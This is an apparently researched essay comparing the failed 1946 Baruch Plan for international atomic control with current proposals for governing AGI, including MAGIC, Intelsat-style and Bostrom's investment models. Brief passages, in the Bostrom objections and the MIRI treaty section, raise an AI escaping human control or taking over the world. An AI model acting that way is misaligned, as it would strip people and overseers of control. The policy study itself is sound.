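The Danish physicist Niels Bohr called for international control of the atomic bomb before anyone had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, describes his meetings with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Bohr wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks before an arms race began. He offered no details on inspection or on what would happen to existing weapons. He left thinking he had persuaded Roosevelt, but the president had mainly begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. A month later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials in charge of American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

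In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada declared themselves in favour of international control of atomic energy. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study it. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its most senior officials. The committee handed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

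### Why inspection alone would not do

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but gave up because producing electricity from uranium and producing bombs involve most of the same steps. If a treaty lets every state process uranium and forbids only the last steps, a lawful plant differs from an unlawful one mainly in its owners' intentions, which inspectors would have to determine.

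The consultants doubted that inspection alone would work. A single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as gauges and account books. They would also need to know where scientists worked, and probably where students did. Few gifted people would want such a dreary job. The staff of an agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, nations that ran these plants themselves would compete, and each would have a reason to cheat first because it suspected the others of cheating.

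The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, run the plants that made fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and do research, including on explosives. Countries could keep the safer activities, such as research reactors and some power stations, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government running an enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement whatever its intent.

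International control of atomic weapons looked manageable because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to be rare. An agency that controlled uranium would therefore control the production of atomic bombs.

The Authority would have had no army, and nothing in the plan could physically stop a government from seizing the plants on its own territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no state would gain much by seizing its share, and to make any seizure obvious early enough for the others to react. Baruch later estimated that a state could produce a bomb within 12 months of a seizure, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Instead of a surprise atomic attack, states would have feared that one of them would seize its plants and build bombs. The others would have had warning, and all would have started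 from a roughly equal position. This is less than Bostrom asks for, but it would have made states less afraid of each other.

Part of the plan's technical basis was weak. The consultants relied on "denaturing" to decide which activities were safe. This meant mixing in another isotope so that reactor fuel would be useless in a bomb, but they admitted that a capable country could reverse the process. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, and several scientists attacked the idea almost at once. Wu (1972) noted in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that nobody had demonstrated it in practice a quarter of a century later. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run many ordinary power stations as well.

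### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch as his representative at the Commission largely because Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he kept the Authority but made the scheme friendlier to business and much harder on violators.

Mining companies had lobbied Baruch against international ownership of mines. According to Wu, Baruch's team settled on the word "dominion", which was vague enough to let firms and governments keep mining under the Authority's rules. The Authority would still manage the plants that made fissile material, own what they produced and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

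Baruch's biggest addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for having a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its staff or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto Security Council action. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the treaty, because a cheat might be only months from a bomb, leaving no time for a long debate.

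Baruch specified the order of events but was vague about dates. States would first agree on a charter. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and gradually take control of raw materials and plants, while the United States released its technical knowledge in stages. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had only once the whole system was working, with penalties in force. Acheson's committee had also declined to name a date for ending production. The early stages still carried some risk for the United States. The committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort to build atomic weapons by as much as a year.

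### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate reversed Baruch's order of steps. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed an immediate ban, with all states destroying their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force. They would consider how to enforce the ban only after that, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The three schemes compare as follows.

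| | Acheson-Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and operates them | The Authority has "dominion"; firms and states may still mine | No international control |
| Plants making fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns the product | No international control |
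| American bombs | No date for ending production; handover comes last | Production and stockpile end once controls work | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Violations | Other states decide how to react to the alarm | Penalties agreed in advance, with no veto | National laws set penalties; the Security Council keeps its veto |

Each government asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its atomic bombs and trusted Stalin not to build any. Truman, quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign officials while the Americans were still making bombs.

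On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further. The Commission produced more reports but admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. According to an American chronology in an archive run by ICAAD, a human-rights group, in November 1951 the Western powers still wanted to base atomic control on the majority's plan unless somebody devised a better one. The Soviet Union replied with another call for a ban.

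By then both countries were building weapons quickly. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on part of the Authority's intended role. It regulates and inspects nuclear activities but does not own them. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, Summerscales (2026) calls this approach more realistic, partly because uranium turned out to be much more common than the consultants had thought. The agency grew out of an American programme that shared civilian nuclear knowledge in return for promises not to build weapons. India and Pakistan were among the countries that accepted this help and later built bombs anyway.

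### Why did it fail?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They also warn that much less is known about the Soviet side than the American one. Even so, the evidence supports some explanations much better than others.

Most of the public argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. In an October 1946 speech covered in Papers Past's *United States’ Stand*, Baruch was still saying that his country would sign nothing that preserved it. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and they could do that with or without a Security Council vote. The Soviet objection was still understandable, because Washington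 and its allies dominated the United Nations and Soviet officials expected the Authority to be American in practice. Baruch had praised the veto's removal so loudly at home that he had little room to concede the point in negotiations.

The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. A better timetable might have helped a little, but because only one side had bombs, almost any sequence would have left one side or the other exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have been easier to reach if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength.

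Inspection was an even harder problem, because any inspection strict enough to reassure the Americans would have endangered the Soviet Union. American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets because they did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. A thorough survey by the Authority would have given them the locations. Stalin had other reasons to dislike foreigners looking around his country, such as concern for the stability of his regime.

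The Soviet position on inspection softened late in 1946. In cables exchanged with his foreign minister, Molotov, Stalin approved permanent inspection bodies that November, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The change also followed a letter from a scientific adviser, who complained that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. This looks more like an attempt to win the argument than to reach agreement. Soviet diplomats later complained that the Americans lost interest in inspection as soon as Moscow offered it, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. This was a little unfair, since the consultants had said from the beginning that inspection alone was not enough.

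The best-supported explanation for the plan's failure is Stalin's own determination to have the bomb. He started a crash programme in August 1945, almost a year before Baruch spoke, and did not seem especially frightened of an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up making a bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's account fits what Stalin did, though a retired diplomat's memory is not proof. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, so Baruch's changes may have done some harm, but they probably did not prevent an agreement.

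There are good reasons to doubt the Americans too. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams (2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, "After all, we've got it and they haven't". Groves thought the Soviet Union would need another decade or two to build a bomb, and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped to use the monopoly as leverage in negotiations. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman, Wallace (1946) listed what other countries could see the United States doing while it talked of peace: testing bombs at Bikini, making more of them, building long-range bombers and seeking air bases over half the globe. He asked how Americans would feel if the positions were reversed. Truman later asked him to resign. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the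 plan and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

At least part of the effort was sincere, since the consultants believed in their scheme, as did many others. Oppenheimer later described Baruch's version as a negotiating position that could never have been a basis for agreement, and wished the two governments had talked directly at the highest level. He also thought that any honest account had to include Soviet non-cooperation.

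If neither government preferred an agreement to having its own bomb, the situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and greater trust would not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement, and think one would have required a change as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content with junior status.

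### Lessons from the attempt

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made seriously considered giving it up. A terrible war had just ended, people had seen what the bomb could do, and scientists had become famous enough for politicians to listen to them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals which normally look naive can become official policy after a shock like this. They also think such proposals may need the support of hard-headed people who care mainly about national power. Baruch was one, and he supported the plan only while it required very little sacrifice from the United States.

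Zaidi and Dafoe found a great deal of confusion. One military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial. Those scientists were the best lobby for international control, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run domestic atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is one case, and that a single large shock could have changed the result. They put more weight on how people behaved along the way than on the plan's failure.

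Politicians who supported control also risked looking weak, and the country risked giving away information without getting anything in return. Zaidi and Dafoe think advocates of cooperation should understand these dangers and try to reduce them, because officials who worry about them will often not say so openly.

### The case for forcing acceptance

Some people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept the plan. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have American bombers destroy its atomic plants with atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for opposing wars, also wanted the United States to threaten war, as part of a plan for world peace. An audience member at one of his speeches recalled him arguing that the Soviet Union would soon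 have the bomb, that a far worse war would then follow sooner or later, and that America should attack first. The evidence that he advocated starting a war, rather than only threatening one, is second-hand.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and if Stalin had refused anyway, the Americans would have had to attack or admit they were bluffing. The threat would also have given him a reason to hide his plants and work faster. Russell's premises are close to Bostrom's, and they can lead the state that is ahead to believe it has a duty to impose a common authority while it still can, even if that means launching the kind of first strike the authority is meant to prevent.

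Wallace called preventive war immoral and stupid. He thought the United States might well destroy the main Soviet cities, but that the Red Army would then occupy Europe, and he asked whether Americans were prepared to bomb European cities as well. The American atomic monopoly did not make a first strike safe, at least for America's allies. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and most Americans were sick of war.

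American officials' overconfidence may have helped keep the peace. Because they expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for many years, they saw little need to share control of it or to attack the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that more alarming estimates of Soviet progress, together with better information about where the Soviet plants were, could have made a strike realistic. An international authority's inspectors would have collected that information. Zaidi and Dafoe also include a successful preventive strike in their short list of events that might have led to international control.

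### Does the comparison with AI hold?

AI today resembles atomic energy in 1946 closely enough that several recent proposals for controlling it take Baruch's name. In both cases, a fast-moving science offers great benefits and poses great dangers, and the leading country has to decide how much it values its lead. AI also seems to have a bottleneck in specialised chips, which an authority could try to control as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have controlled uranium. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train the most capable systems, and only a few factories make the best ones.

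Uranium was a firmer foundation for international control than chips are. The consultants thought people might never reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth. The United States did so with the hydrogen bomb in 1952, but setting off the reaction took an ordinary atomic bomb, so uranium remained indispensable. Chips may not remain as indispensable, because a better algorithm can do the same work with fewer of them. They may not stay scarce either, just as uranium became less scarce after later discoveries.

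A finished AI system is also software, so a thief could make a copy that works as well as the original, possibly without the owner noticing. Inspectors can deal with a bomb by locking it up, but locking up an AI model would not secure any stolen copies. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so controlling hardware would keep some value.

In 1946 governments owned nearly all of the nuclear industry and could have handed it over. The main private interest was in mining, and the mining companies still changed the plan. Most advanced AI is developed by private companies, which would have far more to lose than the mining companies did. Nuclear energy also had almost no civilian use at the time, so strict control would have meant giving up mostly hoped-for benefits rather than existing income. Businesses already use AI in their ordinary work, and AI has no reliable equivalent of denaturing,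 since the same general abilities can serve a drug company or an army.

Verification also looks harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and that controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts relatively little other industry. In 2021 they did see some advantages over 1946, because they thought that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had then, and that their interests were less completely opposed.

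Persuading a government to give up something valuable is also harder with AI, which has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Everyone at the Commission knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but the AI accidents that worry researchers are more subtle and depend more on theory. Even after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, would not accept each other's terms.

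The world survived the Baruch Plan's failure partly because extra warheads added little once both superpowers had a secure second-strike capability. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would similarly stop being useful. If no such point exists, two rivals who fail to agree on controlling AI might have no stable balance to fall back on.

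## How would a single multinational AGI project work?

Several recent proposals would put advanced AI under a shared authority, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have done with atomic energy. One jointly governed body would build the most advanced systems, and everyone else would have to stop trying to build them. No government would then need to worry that a rival's laboratory was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But the joint project might gain that advantage itself. Its members would have to trust one another not to seize it, and countries outside the project would have to trust the members.

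### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most sweeping of these proposals in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They think inspecting an AI system after a company has finished it would be too late, because the system might acquire dangerous abilities during training. They therefore think somebody must be able to stop the training, and that this requires a monopoly.

MAGIC's member states would forbid anyone outside the project to train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would refuse larger jobs, and members would withhold advanced AI chips from countries that did not sign. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

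The consortium would also put safety before speed. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading system in 2023, and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would build stronger models only once they had that proof, and would stop and wait if it never came. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence for such designs yet, and that a less safe but more capable system would win in open competition, which is one reason for giving the consortium a monopoly.

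Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would have no connection to the internet, scientists would know only their own part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Any state could join by treaty, and members would share the benefits, starting with medical and scientific discoveries that cost almost nothing to pass on. Most members would take part in the ban but not in the most sensitive research.

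Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside. They say only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and later turn them into a treaty.

If the United States and China both joined and kept the rules, neither could win a race to AGI at home, so neither would need to attack the other to avoid losing one. But the paper gives no voting rule and no chain of command for the AI that MAGIC would eventually build. Each member would have to wonder whether another was planning to take it. Unlike the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which would have scattered the atomic plants among countries, MAGIC would ideally put everything in one place. A state that seized an atomic plant would still have had to build a bomb, but one that seized a finished AI model could use it as soon as it had enough chips. (The paper does consider a network of fewer than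 ten laboratories, which would be harder to seize but also harder to keep secure.)

Countries that stayed out would be worse off than they are now, because they could not buy the chips to catch up and would know that a foreign consortium was working towards systems they could not match. MAGIC would therefore remove the incentive to strike only if nearly every state capable of striking were a member.

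Even if every country joined, MAGIC would do little about ordinary military AI that slowly makes a rival's deterrent easier to find. Its ban would deal with the danger that somebody builds AGI first, but it would let "narrow" AI flourish, meaning systems built for one job, such as reading medical scans. A system that detects submarine wakes in radar images is also narrow, and might need far less compute than the limit allows.

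### A "CERN for AI"

Other proposals are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. People use the label loosely. For example, Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants scientists to build an institutional response to AI's effect on research, not a monopoly on AGI.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes something closer to MAGIC, but it would grow gradually. A few companies and countries would first work together on chips and data centres that even a powerful state could not break into. Next they would pool their safety research and agree on a plan for going beyond human intelligence. They would combine their efforts to make AI more capable only after that, and then distribute smaller versions of the results around the world. The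 order matters because if a joint project had poor security, one thief could steal everybody's best ideas.

Brundage expects the collaboration to get so far ahead, without an initial worldwide ban, that a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely. The collaboration could then slow down when it needed to, which is hard while several companies are nearly level.

He also disagrees with MAGIC about secrecy. He thinks the finished models have to stay secret, but the project as a whole should be as open as possible, with strong protection for whistleblowers and public investigations of any security failure. He worries that other countries would see a secret crash programme as an attempt to race ahead of them, whether or not it was one. This matters for first strikes because a government that can see what a rival is doing has less reason to assume the worst. But openness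 about intentions would not do much to reassure a government that feared the project's lead itself. A lead big enough to make cheating hopeless for a small company might also look decisive to a large country outside the project.

### What Intelsat was

The research group Forethought prefers a different precedent, Intelsat. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States set up this global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States had the technology and money to do it alone, but it shared the project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have undermined that.

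Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, which would own and manage the network. The Americans kept the group small to move quickly and left the United Nations out, partly because developing countries were likely to want one vote each. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

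Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start and never less than 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some Europeans. If they held out for 60 days, another 8.5 per cent was enough for certain decisions, and Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly that much between them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

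The allies accepted these terms because the agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology that it could have kept. It is weaker evidence that the United States would share a technology that could disarm other countries. Armed forces had their own satellites, and taking over Intelsat's would not have let anyone conquer the world. The United States also traded away later influence because it expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse this bargain if it expected AI to make its lead grow.

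### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed design on this history and includes a draft treaty. It is a work in progress, and the group has no current plans to continue this line of research. In a forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the author, philosopher William MacAskill, says he has become less sure the project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI safe.

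The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking allies that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan, China, the European Union and any company worth more than a trillion dollars could join later by buying shares.

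Members would promise not to train any model with more than $10^{27}$ operations unless the project approved and could check that the model could not automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, although the project could change it. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a project with no close competitor could pause for a few months at the most dangerous point.

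Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they had verifiably stayed below the limit and had not attacked a member. They would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty and to give them a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this and could not trade in anything related to AI.

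Several features are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the project's computing would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill suspects that Washington would reject this. He suggests an alternative in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

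The models would be encrypted, and unlocking them would take six of the nine founders. One standard way to divide the key is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides it on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. Six determine a more complicated curve, so if each founder held one point, any six could reconstruct the curve and read off the key, while five would learn nothing about it. This method protects a stored model better than one in use, because ordinary chips can run a model only after it is decrypted.

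The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were, with permanent terms required within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If progress were slow, this would be a sensible way to avoid settling the future too early. In an intelligence explosion, five years could be far too long, because whoever controlled the project in its first months might no longer need anyone's consent.

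### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Companies and individuals could buy these shares for the profits but would get no votes.

Suppose first that countries buy all the shares on sale and that every share carries a vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, and the other countries together would have only 48 per cent, so no major decision could pass without American agreement. The United States and all eight other founders would have 67 per cent, just over the 66.7 per cent needed.

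Forethought's second condition for major decisions is that at least six of the nine founders agree. Since American votes are indispensable, the six must include the United States, and any four of the other eight founders could block a decision. If those eight held equal shares, the United States and five allies would have 61.4 per cent of the votes and would still need about 5.3 percentage points more from others.

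The balance changes if some shares do not vote. If votes count as a proportion of voting shares only, the figures are as follows.

| Shares that vote | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

The middle case would arise if companies bought all the shares on offer. It could also arise at the beginning, since the project would sell those shares in stages. The last case is possible because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that were merely in good standing might receive profits without votes. In both cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule about six founders would restrain it. That rule is in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty, so under the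 treaty as written the United States could sometimes pass any major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

Forethought warns that its specifics are almost certainly wrong, and drafters could easily fix this one by counting votes against all the shares and writing the founders' rule into the treaty. The division between ordinary and major decisions would be harder to fix. The list of major decisions includes choosing the AI company, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model and punishing violations, but not approving a large training run outside the project. Read literally, the treaty would let the United States approve its own runs, as long as it accepted the checks on automated research. And because enforcement is a major decision, the United States could block any penalty against itself, which is the kind of veto Baruch had refused to accept.

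### Allies and outsiders

Intelsat for AGI would do little to reduce the risk of a disarming strike among its founders, because they are already unlikely to attack one another. All are friendly democracies, and only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons. The danger for the other eight founders is that the United States will build AGI alone and leave them powerless. The votes, kill switches and divided keys are meant to address that danger, though they may not hold under pressure.

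The states most likely to consider a first strike would be outside the founding group. China could join, but only on the terms open to any latecomer. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent and persuaded every country in good standing to vote with it, together they would have 33 per cent, and blocking a major decision that all nine founders supported would take more than 33.3 per cent. China would have no kill switch and no part of the key. The founders could also remove a country's good standing without any outside votes.

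Countries outside the project would therefore have to rely on a promise for their security. Forethought expects the prospect of a project powerful enough to govern the world to tempt other countries to steal its models, cut corners on safety or bomb its data centres, so it wants them to have large benefits and credible assurances. The benefits are fairly concrete, but the assurances are harder to believe because nobody outside the project could enforce them once it had a decisive advantage.

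An American project without partners would face the same problem. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, advises the leaders of such a project to plan for military threats and sabotage as they get close to AGI. They would need a way to use their advantage peacefully, without taking away adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

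A coalition would be somewhat safer than the United States alone. It would have fewer potential enemies and control more of the chip industry. An attacker would have to hit data centres in several countries and might find itself at war with all of them. This makes a strike riskier, but a coalition would also leave the remaining outsiders less hope of catching up peacefully, and larger training runs would give them less time to decide. If AI also made their nuclear forces vulnerable, they would have a strong reason to act before the project finished. The design could therefore give members and outsiders more incentive to strike each other, unless China and Russia came to believe they would be safe under an American majority.

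### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes something much more modest than the global institution Bostrom argued for in 2019. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people all over the world would be invited to buy shares in them. Bostrom is not strongly convinced that this is the best model, but he wants people to compare it with the others and points out that it is close to how AI is developed now.

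There could be one leading company or several. In his single-company example, "AGI Corp" is a public company based in the United States. Foreign governments, including rivals, could own shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The American government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad. Foreign countries might also hold digital keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries sent a regular signal. Halting the project would take two-thirds of them acting together.

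A small group of shareholders could control a widely owned company. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom class, that 1 per cent would carry 91 per cent of the votes. A country that owned 20 per cent of the company, all in bottom-class shares, would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but he also suggests reserving the stronger shares for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common set of AI rules.

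He prefers companies mainly because they would save time. If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not manage to negotiate a treaty, raise hundreds of billions of dollars and build a new organization before it arrives. Companies already exist, private investors can fund them, and the people who run AI firms would resist this plan less than nationalization. An international laboratory with staff from all over the world would also find it very hard to keep out spies.

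Bostrom also thinks American property law may be more reliable than American treaties. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after victory. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts follow the law, even if the Senate ratified the treaty. But the Constitution forbids the government to take shareholders' property, including that of foreign shareholders, without due process and fair payment.

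He compares the fairness of his model with that of a project owned by the American public. He estimates inequality in world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This is an argument against nationalization more than against Intelsat for AGI, which would give some shares to every country in good standing.

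### Objections and replies

One of several objections on the forum LessWrong came from a reader who had declined to invest early in the AI company Anthropic because he did not want to add to the danger. He complained that the model would give enormous fortunes, and perhaps lasting power, to founders and early investors who he thought had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to punish people for investing under the rules of the time. Governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily, provided the rates stayed well short of confiscation.

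Another reader doubted that the model would work if a Chinese company took the lead, since investors there have weaker legal protection. Bostrom thinks this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is a fair point, but his case depends on property rights being stronger than promises between governments, so it is weaker for a project based in China.

A third reader objected that nothing in the plan would stop a company, or an AI acting on its own, from taking over the world. Bostrom answered that a takeover by AI is a danger under every model of governance. Under his, at least, either the company or the government that regulates it could refuse to go ahead, while in a government project only the government could. But the company and the government would both be American, so this would reassure Americans more than anyone else. Bostrom told a reader who wanted AGI stopped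 altogether that his paper compares ways of governing its development and does not address whether it should happen.

### Would shareholders hold their fire?

A rival that owned part of AGI Corp would lose money by attacking it. In the game between two frightened states, a strike is justified once the chance of being attacked reaches about 9.5 per cent. If striking also meant losing shares worth 5, that threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. The rival's leaders might care even more if their own savings were at stake. Bostrom hopes that owning shares would make rivals a little less desperate to compete or sabotage.

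Shares do much less to reduce the fear itself. The US Constitution guarantees payment for property the government takes, but not control. Even if a Chinese fund received a fair price for its stake, China could still face an American government with superintelligence. The protection is also weakest for investors from hostile countries, who matter most here, because the United States can freeze those countries' assets in an emergency. Bostrom notes that existing rules for defence companies can limit the votes and information that foreign owners receive. Washington would probably apply such rules to AGI just when a rival most wanted to know what was going on.

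He accepts that shareholding on this scale would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI projects, even if they trusted the United States to respect their investment. They might stop if racing had become obviously suicidal, but then their main reason would be fear of the technology. The model therefore gives rivals a modest reason not to strike but does not remove their strongest reason to do so.

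Bostrom argues that none of the other designs, such as a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI, would by itself end competing projects. That would take a binding agreement among every state able to build AGI. If states could reach one, they might be able to combine it with almost any form of ownership, including the one he proposes, although he concedes that some might give up their programmes for a joint project but not for an American company. They could also agree to the ban and postpone building AGI, without having to decide who should control it.

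## How would an international authority that restricts AI work?

An authority that only restricted AI would set limits on AI development and check that everyone kept to them. Like a weapons inspectorate, it would build nothing itself. Its members would need good ways to detect cheating and some way to stop it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give the most detailed version of this design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. They mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape human control and wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Preventing war is a secondary aim, but they include AI that weakens deterrence and rewards a first strike among the dangers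 a halt would reduce.

### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while other countries would find it very hard to buy any. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

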